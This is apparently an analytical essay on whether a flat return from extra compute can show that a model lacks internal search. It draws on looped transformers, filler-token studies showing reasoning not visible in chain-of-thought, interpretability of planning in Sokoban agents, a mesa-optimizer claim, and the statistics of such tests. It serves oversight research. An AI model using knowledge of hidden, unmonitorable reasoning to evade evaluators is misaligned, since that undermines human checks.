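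Ordinary language models have no loop, and adding one without further training tends to worsen performance. *Closing the Loop* (2026) ran the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained model, repeatedly and found that performance fell at later iterations. Developers can try to add the ability to use extra steps through further training. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) takes a pretrained transformer with 16 blocks of layers, turns the middle four into a loop, and continues training with a random number of passes through the loop, averaging 4, 8 or 32.

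The gains from looping need not come from search either. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, small networks learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, a two-layer network was right 7.5% of the time, while a network that looped two layers six times was right 78% of the time. The task offers no plans to choose between, because each expression has only one value and a network can compute it by working through the operations in order.

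### A search circuit with a flat curve

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, varied the number of steps in small networks and examined how the networks worked. They trained five variants of one four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems. Each problem lists statements of the form "A is B", which are the edges of a graph, and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting node. In training, the right candidate was three to six edges away. The harder tests used distances of seven to twelve.

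The variants differ in what happens between the question and the answer:

| Variant | Intermediate computation | Signs of step-by-step search | Accuracy with five, six or seven positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | none | almost none | no positions to vary |
| Chain-of-thought | writes out a proof | some | not reported |
| Pause-token | processes six copies of one content-free token | almost none | sensitive to seven |
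| Full-latent | produces six vectors, then answers from the vectors and the question | moderate | sensitive to five |
| Bottleneck-latent | produces six vectors, then answers from the vectors alone | strong | stable |

A *pause token* is a kind of filler that the model meets in training. In the two latent variants, the network feeds its own final activations back in as the next input. If n is the length of the question, h is the final layer's activation at a given position and N rescales it, the six vectors are

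z₁ = N(hₙ), and zₜ₊₁ = N(hₙ₊ₜ) for t = 1 to 5

Each vector passes through all four layers to produce the next, so these steps add depth. Pause tokens add positions, but the network processes them without feeding its final output back in.

Four of the variants did well at the distances used in training, and Direct did somewhat worse. At longer distances, the two latent variants were clearly the best and chain-of-thought was the worst, although it had learned from worked proofs.

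Cheng and Zhang then looked for a search that spreads outward from the starting node by comparing each variant's activations with the sets of nodes reachable in one step, two steps and so on. In Bottleneck-latent, later vectors matched more distant sets. This pattern was weaker in Full-latent and almost absent in Direct and Pause-token. Direct and Pause-token relied substantially on a shortcut, the number of statements that point to each candidate, which tends to be lower for the right candidate in the training graphs. Redirecting one or two edges irrelevant to the solution strongly affected their accuracy.

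Cheng and Zhang also patched activations, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. They built pairs of problems that differed only by two exchanged edges, which made the other candidate correct. Then they copied a vector from the run on one problem into the run on the other. If the search works outward, exchanging edges near the start should affect the answer through early vectors, and exchanging deeper edges should affect it only through later ones. Bottleneck-latent showed this pattern clearly, Full-latent less clearly and Pause-token not at all.

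The process in Bottleneck-latent has been traced to eight of its 20 main components. With only these eight active in the recurrent steps, the network made the same choice as the full version in 90.9% of problems at the longer distances. Without them it agreed 52.7% of the time, close to chance for two candidates. One attention head finds statements that begin with a node the search has reached and retrieves the nodes they lead to. Another component helps carry the result into the next vector, and several heads match what the search has found against the two candidates. The network follows several branches and picks between two candidates according to where the branches lead, though it doesn't choose a first move as a player would.

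This variant kept its accuracy on the longer problems with five, six and seven positions. The argument from flat returns would therefore rule out search in the variant where the evidence for search is strongest. Cheng and Zhang read the same flat curve as support for search. A single step in this network can cover more than one edge, so they had predicted that adding or removing one step would make hardly any difference.

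Five to seven positions is a narrow range, only one position on either side of the training value. The curve might rise steeply from one position to five, and it might rise or collapse at 20. The result also can't show whether the seventh position was useless because the search had already finished or because the network had never learned to use it. Cheng and Zhang limit their conclusions to small models and an artificial task.

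### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, give an ordinary language model extra positions, which can each draw on the question and on earlier fillers. The number of layers stays the same, so fillers allow more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of dependent ones. The extra positions could let a search hold more branches, though not run for more rounds.

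Early tests found no benefit in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether this was a limit of transformers in general or of what those models had learned. They chose a task called 3SUM, in which the input is a list of vectors of digits and the model must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens:

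xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = **0** (mod 10)

In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, for example, the last three entries sum to zero modulo 10 in each digit. Filler tokens suit the task of finding such triples because each filler position can add one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third entry brings the sum to zero.

Pfau and colleagues trained transformers with 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 vectors, the model without filler tokens reached 66% accuracy, close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as many steps. The model with fillers reached 100%. Half of its training examples contained fillers, and the other half contained the written-out sums of pairs, which demonstrated a method that works in parallel.

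The models needed the demonstrations to benefit from fillers. On lists of 14, models trained on fillers alone stayed at about 71%, no better than models without fillers. Pfau and colleagues also trained models on worked solutions in which each step depends on the one before, but those models learned nothing they could use with fillers. The task, the architecture and the extra positions were the same throughout, so the difference came from the training data. A model has to learn to use extra computation, and it can lack this ability even when its architecture would support it.

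Larger models later became able to use filler tokens without being trained to do so. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them, and 51.0% when the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the problem. A reader suspected that the wording of the prompt had caused the gain, so Greenblatt tested the wording and the fillers separately. The model solved 45.8% when the prompt announced the fillers but left them out, and 50.4% when it included them without explanation. The extra positions therefore seem to matter more than any hint in the instructions.

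Greenblatt also repeated the problem several times instead of adding fillers. The two methods did not always agree:

| Model and task | Neither | Fillers | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, competition problems | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o, competition problems | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2, arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
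| Gemini 3 Pro, arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.2 shows no significant gain from fillers but gains eight points when the problem is repeated. Gemini 3 Pro loses 21 points with fillers and gains 15 with repeats. Repeating a problem can help in ways other than adding positions, because a model processes text from left to right and can interpret the second copy in light of the first. Still, a tester who tried only fillers would have concluded that GPT-5.2 could not use a longer prompt. The amount of filler also matters. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% without fillers, 58.7% with fillers that counted to 100, and 55.5% with fillers that counted to 1,000.

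The ability to use extra steps remains uneven in newer models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with filler that counted from 1 to 100. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on four-digit multiplication but nothing on multi-step arithmetic. GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either task. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8% on arithmetic, so it had almost no room to improve. Counting did not help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but some other filler sequences did, and all 17 kinds of filler helped it count the variables in code.

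*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, ICML 2026) examines what two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at filler positions. On systems of equations, fillers raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. In another task, the models added numbers such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers translated the activations at each filler position into the number they most resembled. The first atomic number appeared at early fillers, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the two atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

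Brauer and colleagues then copied the stored filler activations from one question into another. In a task that added a number to a single fact, this moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The fillers evidently carry information that the model uses. But the numbers found in them are successive parts of one calculation, with no rival answers or plans among them. On the systems of equations, these numbers emerge in the same layer order as when DeepSeek V3 answers without fillers, but are spread over more positions.

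Some gains may not involve any calculation about the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the fillers in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. The fillers still helped on multiplication without worked examples. They suggest that the fillers may have changed how the model distributes its attention, or merely shifted the positions of the words.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to strengthen Qwen3-235B's ability to use fillers through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model came to prefer certain fillers and more often got at least one of eight attempts right, but the accuracy of a single attempt hardly improved. They speculate that the model might use the fillers to search internally over several candidate answers, but they have no direct evidence for this and note that more varied attempts would be enough to explain the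 result. Neither reinforcement learning nor training on examples produced a benefit from fillers that lasted into testing. A tester who suspects that a curve is flat because the model lacks practice therefore can't count on extra training to show whether that is the reason.

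## Sokoban agents that plan, with large and small returns

Guez and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Sokoban, and later researchers traced how networks of the same design store, build and revise plans. This lets us check the compute test unusually directly, by comparing an agent's returns to added compute with what happens inside it.

### The game and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time around a walled grid and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there for good. The levels in these experiments have an 8×8 playable area with four boxes and four targets, and the agent has about 120 moves to put every box on a target.

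Guez and colleagues sorted their levels by difficulty. The unfiltered set came from a random generator. For the medium set, they kept only levels that a small network had failed in ten attempts with its memory reset at every move. For the hard set, they kept levels that a larger network with a working memory had also failed ten times. A single short computation therefore tends to fail on the medium levels, which makes them a good place to look for gains from extra time.

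Their main architecture is the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. When it updates a square, it uses the current board, the square's own previous numbers and those of the neighboring squares. A DRC(D,N) network stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. Each run is a *tick*. If i(t) is the encoded board at move t and f is one run through the stack, the state s develops as

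s(t, 0) = s(t − 1, N)

s(t, n) = f(i(t), s(t, n − 1)) for n = 1 to N

The state carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation at its second move that it began before its first. Each layer also receives a summary of its activations across the whole board, which moves information between distant squares quickly. The agent learns from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, minus a small penalty for every step.

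A *thinking step* is a turn on which the tester forces the agent to stand still. The network runs its usual N ticks, so k thinking steps add k × N ticks, or k × N × D sequential layers of computation. In DRC(3,3), the most studied version, five thinking steps add 15 ticks and 45 layers.

### The case for the test

Guez and colleagues tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, so their gain of about 5% did not come from just one training run. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and got a similar result. Six thinking steps let it solve 4.7% more levels, and the gain shrank slightly by 16 steps.

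The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions, and on levels where the agent could put a box on a target early but doing so would cause problems later. On levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it placed its first box about four moves too early without them. Part of the gain may come from preventing a ruinous first move. But even without thinking steps, the first box reached its target after more than six moves on average, so in many levels the extra time must have changed a later decision. However, the benefit did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve the level, which fits less well with search. If the network does search, the levels that are hard for it are evidently different from those that are hard for A*.

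*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a sharper test, for which Bush and colleagues built levels around a trap. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. An agent that works backwards from the far end should need more time to discover this problem when the corridor is longer. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, their DRC(3,3) agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels. This pattern is hard to explain as merely a benefit of delay.

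The same agent gains much more from thinking steps on some sets of levels than on others. On a related set of 200 trap levels, it solved none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. On unseen levels from the unfiltered set, it already solved 97.3%, so thinking steps could add at most 2.7 percentage points.

Measured returns also depend on the range of compute tested. On Taufeeque and colleagues' levels, the agent gained 4.7% from its first six thinking steps but did slightly worse with 16 steps than with six. But when Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage so that the network could play on larger boards, it solved one difficult level only after 128 thinking steps.

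### Reading the agent's plans

Gains from waiting don't show what the network does while it waits, so Bush and colleagues first checked whether their agent represents its future moves. They then examined how those representations develop, and finally altered them to see whether the agent's behavior changed.

For the first stage, they guessed that a plan would take the form of a map. One map would show, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another would show the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each square gets one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. If g is the list of 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square, a probe scores label k as

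score(k) = w_k · g

where w_k is a list of 32 weights. The whole probe has only 160 parameters, which leaves it little capacity to work out a solution for itself. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases found, and runs from 0 to 1. For the agent's own movements, probes on the last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the four directions. Probes that saw only what was on that square of the board scored at most 0.23.

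The method can also rule out a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tried to decode the plan as an ordered list of upcoming actions. Probes with 10,240 parameters, trained on the entire layer, did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. The agent seems to store where things will go rather than the order of its actions.

In the second stage, they read the maps at every tick. In levels designed for the purpose, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, until they met. Some routes later disappeared. In one level, the map first showed a short push down a corridor that would have cut the agent off from another box, but a longer route replaced it a few ticks later. In others, the routes for two boxes first led to the same target, and then one of them changed to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent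 formed a new one, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old route. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often the agent revises its plans. Across 1,000 episodes, the maps predicted the agent's later behavior increasingly well over the 15 ticks of five thinking steps.

The third stage tested whether the agent uses the maps. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares of the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. These are the shares of levels that the agent then solved by the long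 route:

| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results with the random vectors varied widely, so the gap at layer 1 for boxes is less reliable than the others. Steering also worked less well without the "never" vectors, especially for the agent's own route. Still, the maps clearly influence what the agent does over many moves.

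In an experiment on the trap levels, the researchers gave the agent no extra steps but added the direction that a finished plan would have had at the mouth of the corridor. At the right layer and strength, this let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. The edit supplied part of what the agent would have worked out with extra steps, which suggests that extra steps help because they let the agent complete its plan.

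Finally, they examined the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The probes became more accurate as the agent began to benefit from thinking steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation alone would prove little, but it fits the results of the interventions. For DRC(3,3), the compute test and the internal evidence agree.

### The same added depth, with different returns

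Bush and colleagues also trained two agents that each apply nine layers of computation per move. DRC(9,1) has nine layers and runs each once, while DRC(1,9) has one layer and runs it nine times. Five thinking steps therefore add the same depth to either agent, 45 layers in sequence.

| | DRC(9,1) | DRC(1,9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks before the first move | 1 | 9 |
| Extra ticks from five thinking steps | 5 | 45 |
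| Unseen levels solved | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| Additional medium levels solved with five thinking steps | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| Where probes find the maps | layers 6 to 9 | its only layer |
| Do interventions redirect the agent? | yes, at some layers | yes |

By the compute test, DRC(9,1) looks like a planner but DRC(1,9) barely does, because its gain is so small that a modest sample of levels might not distinguish it from zero. Yet the probes found both maps in DRC(1,9), and interventions steered the agent's route very reliably and the boxes' routes somewhat less reliably. The maps also became more accurate during thinking steps, so the internal plan was improving even though the number of solved levels hardly changed.

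If anything, the internal evidence is clearer in the agent with the smaller return. In DRC(9,1), the agent with the larger return, the interventions worked only after the researchers multiplied the vectors by four, and editing the box map had the most effect in a different layer from the one where the map was easiest to read. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent copies its box plan across several layers but revises it in only one.

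DRC(1,9) gains little even though it fails about 15% of the ordinary levels. One likely reason is that its plan has already gone through nine rounds of revision before the first move, whereas DRC(9,1)'s has gone through one. In the levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, DRC(9,1) takes more moves to arrive at a plan. Another likely reason is limited capacity. Running a layer repeatedly adds no parameters, so DRC(1,9) is as small as a network that runs its single layer once, and some levels may need a kind of reasoning that this layer can't perform however often it runs. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but both are compatible with planning.

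### A network without memory

The third agent is a ResNet, a standard feedforward design in which each block of layers adds a correction to the previous block's output. It has 24 blocks and keeps nothing from one move to the next. If a tester makes it stand still, it receives the same board, performs the same computation and makes the same choice. Its returns from thinking steps are therefore zero, whatever it computes within a pass. Such networks can still play well. Guez and colleagues found that a large ResNet solved 96% of test levels, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3).

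Bush and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that their ResNet plans. Using probes, they could decode both maps from its activations. The box map became easier to decode until about the 10th block and the map of the agent's movements until about the 16th, after which each became harder. This order would make sense if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how the agent could get behind them. They also displayed the box map block by block in four levels. It became a complete solution by the 10th block in only two of them. In one level, the early blocks assigned two boxes to the same target and later blocks redirected one, as in the recurrent agent.

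Interventions, again with vectors multiplied by four, worked very well at the first block for both the agent's route and the box's route. It is strange that they worked best there, because the probes were more accurate at later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan at the first block and refines it afterwards. But an edit that early might also change how the network represents the board, for example by making a square look blocked, and any competent player would then take the other route.

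The evidence shows that the ResNet represents its future moves and that edits along the same directions redirect it. It doesn't show whether the network compares alternatives or how often it discards a bad route. Bush and colleagues report no thinking-step test for the ResNet.

### Pacing in circles

An agent can also give itself thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their DRC(3,3) sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Every step reduces the agent's reward, but the network also runs three more ticks at each step while the boxes stay where they are, so a loop of N steps has much the same effect as N thinking steps.

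Several observations support this reading. Most loops begin within the first five moves, when a mistake does the most harm and the plan is least complete. Six forced thinking steps remove about three-quarters of these early loops. The researchers also collected 13,702 loops on medium levels and replaced each one with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then repeated at least the first 30 moves it had made after the loop, which is the length of a typical solution. Their ResNet would be trapped forever if it returned to an earlier position, and it almost never loops, so training can evidently remove loops when they do serious damage.

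The evidence is too weak to say that the agent represents its own stalling. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop scored an F1 of 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The habit may have survived training simply because levels in which the agent looped tended to turn out better.

Pacing reduces the measured return because it gives the agent thinking steps even in the run that is meant to have none. Suppose that in 10 of 100 levels, the agent's first choice would make the level unsolvable, but a few steps of waiting would correct it. An agent that never paced would solve ten more levels when given thinking steps. An agent that paced in eight of those ten would solve only two more, though both plan equally well. A tester can't detect this from the number of solved levels alone, but can by also counting loops and checking whether they disappear when the agent has to wait.

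### Returns that shrink with training

Better heuristics can also hide planning by reducing the benefit of extra thinking. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of eight thinking steps throughout training. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million training steps, after which it kept growing on hard levels but fell on medium ones.

They suggest that the agent learned better heuristics for the medium levels, perhaps including when to grab a target at once and when to wait. If it makes a good first move without finishing its plan, there is no mistake for the extra ticks to correct. A tester who used only medium levels would see the returns decline and might conclude that training was replacing planning with learned responses. Testing the same network on hard levels over the same period would suggest the opposite.

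### How the network builds a route

Later work on the same network lets us check whether the planning machinery was still there. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, for a total of 96. One of these numbers taken across the whole board is called a *channel*. In 59 of the 96 channels, which they call *path channels*, the researchers could read planned movement without a probe. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

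Stopping the path channels from carrying information forward from earlier steps reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to a random 37 of the path channels by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the more distant future. This lets the network plan to push one box right across a square and, later, another box down across it.

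Routes grow through *plan extension kernels*, small tables of weights that pass activation between neighboring squares. Let R(x) be the value of the "box right" channel at square x of a row. In simplified form, the update is

new R(x) = σ(a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + other inputs)

where a and b are positive and σ keeps the result within bounds. The first term extends a route forwards: a box pushed right from square x − 1 arrives at x and can continue. The second extends it backwards: if the plan needs a box at x + 1, a push from x will bring it there. Suppose a box stands on square 1 and its target is square 7. The network marks square 1 because of the box and square 6 because of the target. One extension adds squares 2 and 5, the next adds 3 and 4, and the route is complete. Working from the box alone would have taken five extensions. Similar kernels connect channels for different directions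 and so produce turns, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

Walls and other obstacles contribute negative activation, which the same kernels pass back along the route. In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a junction, continued straight up, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activation then spread back from this dead end and weakened the upward branch. This allowed the other branch at the junction to grow until it met the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the dead end to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

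They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels in which part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. It prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 49% in the short-term ones. The second figure is probably lower because negative values have another use. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a slightly stronger direction soon eliminates the others. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the channels at first, then one disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

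This pattern of mutual suppression was in place after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, and later training strengthened it without changing its form. It therefore persisted through the long period in which thinking steps became less useful on medium levels, so the loss of this part of the mechanism did not cause that decline. The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and mutual suppression in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

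The mechanism also has a limited range. On a 40×40 board, the activation of a route fades after 10 to 15 squares, because training on small boards never required longer routes. The original network still had not connected its route after 50 moves, or 150 ticks, so more time alone seems unlikely to help. Strengthening the weights that maintain the network's state let it solve the level.

### From a plan to a search

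An agent can have a plan without having searched for it. Taufeeque and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024, defining a plan as a sequence of actions that the agent intends to take, whether or not it considered any others. They regarded the evidence for a plan as conclusive, but wrote that their probes gave "very little evidence in favor of search". They had seen the agent drop one route and adopt another, but had not found two plans represented at the same time or any value used to choose between them. The agent's behavior suggested search to them, but they could not rule out heuristics that span several moves.

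The 2025 paper supplies much of the missing evidence by showing that rival routes are active together, identifying a process that eliminates one of them, and testing that process causally. The extension kernels act as a partial model of the game because they encode where a box ends up after a push and the negative values stop routes at walls. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activation strength along a route also acts as its value.

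This value is crude. In one experiment, the network started with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network evidently favors the route that connects first or most strongly, rather than comparing lengths. It usually picks short routes because they have less distance to cover.

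For a single box, the network generates alternative routes, eliminates those that run into obstacles and settles on one that connects, which is enough to count as search in a modest sense. A critic could object that the network takes whichever route connects first without evaluating the routes, but breadth-first search finds short routes in the same way. The nine-node program also took the first path that reached the target, without calculating the length of any path.

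The evidence of planning is weaker for whole levels. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second and then returns to the first, and the researchers can't yet explain what determines when it switches. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan it follows for no apparent reason. Nobody has shown that the network compares complete solutions, in which the order of the boxes matters as much as their routes.

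Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a proven example of a mesa-optimizer that acts in a world. That depends on a generous reading of Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that a mesa-optimizer explicitly represent its objective. The activations mark promising routes, but the bias toward short ones exists only in how fast routes grow, and no part of the network is known to score a finished plan.

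## How much evidence a flat result gives

A flat result can make search less likely without proving that it is absent. By Bayes' rule,

odds of search after a flat result = odds before × P(flat | search) / P(flat | no search)

Nobody has measured these probabilities for any class of networks, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that search is as likely as not before the test, that a system without search shows flat returns with probability 0.95, and that a system with search does so with probability 0.6. After a flat result, the probability of search is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95), or about 39%. If the test would catch nine searchers in ten, the 0.6 becomes 0.1 and the probability of search falls to about 10%. The result also depends on the starting point:

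| Probability of search before the test | After a flat result, if the test catches 40% of searchers | After a flat result, if it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 49% |

To lower the chance that a model searches internally from 50% to 1%, which is closer to what people mean by certifying, the test would have to catch about 99% of models that do search.

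A test can be this weak without having one obvious fault. Suppose each of the four assumptions behind the argument from flat returns holds with probability 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so about 59% of searchers would show flat returns. For the test to detect 90% of searchers, each assumption would have to hold with a probability of about 97%.

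Repeated tests of the same network are far from independent, because a network that never learned to use extra steps will fail to use them every time. Three independent flat results from the weaker test would lower an even chance of search to about 20%, but three from the same network would lower it less.

### Fossils, bear tracks and missing gains

As Brewer summarizes it in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, a principle worked out by the philosopher Elliott Sober in 2009 holds that missing evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis when the evidence was very likely to turn up if the hypothesis were true, and hardly at all when it was unlikely to turn up anyway. According to Brewer, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" first appeared in an 1895 paper, which credited it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from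 missing evidence when he rejected a theory that the sea had once covered the land, because the sea would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few.

Missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false (Stephens, 2011, *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*). A flat result therefore counts against search only if searchers gain from extra steps more often than other systems do. They may not, since recurrent networks gain from extra steps on prefix sums, which involve no search. If systems without search gained in 40% of tests, as often as the searchers in the weaker test above, a flat result would leave the probability of search at 50%.

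Stephens also requires that someone has looked. A person who never checks the snow around a cabin will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear has visited. A tester with a fixed-depth network cannot look, because the network has no internal compute setting to raise, so the probability of search stays the same. Background knowledge also matters, because missing tracks are no evidence that a bear stayed away if a friend at the cabin always covers them up. Similarly, pacing during the baseline run hides part of a Sokoban agent's gain.

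In a reply to Sober, Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts that a failed search for a fossil counts against the species having existed, but denies that the evidence has an objective strength. The chance of finding no fossil of a real species depends on where it lived, how its remains might have fossilized and where the expedition dug, and researchers can reasonably disagree about all of these. The same problem affects the compute test:

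P(flat | search) = Σ P(flat | search, aᵢ) × P(aᵢ)

Here each aᵢ is one combination of true and false assumptions. Two testers who disagree about whether training taught a network to use extra steps will also disagree about how much evidence the same flat curve gives. Strevens points out that a successful dig avoids this difficulty, because nobody finds fossils of a species that never existed. A gain in a compute test does not avoid it, because gains can have causes other than search.

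Brewer defends a more practical use of missing evidence. Some geologists infer from the absence of certain rocks that plate tectonics began late in Earth's history, even though early examples of those rocks might easily have been destroyed. Brewer thinks the inference is worthwhile because it leads researchers to investigate how the rocks form and survive. A flat result could be useful in the same way, by prompting a tester to check the four assumptions. The easiest to check is that the measurement can detect the gain.

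### How many levels a tester needs

Suppose a tester runs an agent on the same levels with and without extra steps. Each level scores 1 if the extra steps turn a failure into a success, −1 if they do the opposite and 0 if the outcome doesn't change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average score over n levels as

SE = √(Var(score) / n)

If 5% of levels change outcome, the variance of the per-level change is about 0.05. With 1,000 levels, the standard error is √(0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the true gain is 0.8 points, like that of the Sokoban agent DRC(1,9), the extra steps on average turn 29 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures. The measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level, so the tester would miss a true gain of 0.8 points about four times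 in five.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of levels needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.8 points,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.008² ≈ 6,100

With 1,000 levels, the smallest gain that the tester would detect 80% of the time is about 2 points.

This difference changes how much a flat result lowers the probability of search. Suppose the prior probability of search is 50%, every system that searches gains 0.8 points from added compute, and other systems gain nothing. A flat result on 1,000 levels then lowers the probability of search only to about 45%, while one on 6,100 levels lowers it to about 17%.

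Using the same levels in both conditions greatly reduces the number of levels needed. If the agent solves about 85% of levels and the tester instead draws a separate set of 1,000 for each condition, the standard error rises to about 1.6 points. Detecting the same gain with separate sets would take about 31,000 levels per condition.

When a system's answers are partly random, testers can also reduce the noise by averaging several attempts at each problem. In Miller's 198-question example, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging can make much smaller differences detectable. Many levels generated from one template give less information than the same number of unrelated levels. Miller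 found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large.

A tester should therefore report how large a gain the result leaves possible, instead of just calling the curve flat. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes this practice for a different problem, detecting whether retraining has changed a model's behavior. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, then measures changes of known strength. When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. If 1,000 levels show an average gain of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval still includes gains of up to 1.4 points. Larger samples would not correct systematic errors, such as the rendering fault that corrupted a robot's camera images.

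### Conditions for an informative test

The other three assumptions depend on the system and the problems as well as the sample. A flat result is stronger evidence if it meets four conditions.

**A flat result is stronger evidence if training varied the compute setting.** *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) tested models trained with a fixed number of loops. Each model did best at the number of loops it had trained with, and one trained with nine loops did much worse with twelve. Varied training may not help beyond the range it covered. *ARLoop* (2026) describes models that trained with up to four loops and predicted text no better with five to eight, although the researchers trained extra parameters for the added loops. The setting must also vary independently of the problem. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) contrasts networks that choose the number of loops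 at random with networks that tie it to the length of the input. Networks that tie it to length train with many loop counts but only one for each length, so their training never includes an extra loop on a problem of the same length.

**The system still fails many of the problems.** These should be failures that more steps could plausibly correct, such as problems with longer solutions.

**The test covers a wide range of steps.** *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studied networks that determine which nodes of a graph are connected. Running them beyond their training depth helped only within a limited range, so a tester who tried one large value could miss the gain. The test should also include step counts well below the usual number, because if a search has already finished by the usual number, gains from adding steps appear only at lower counts.

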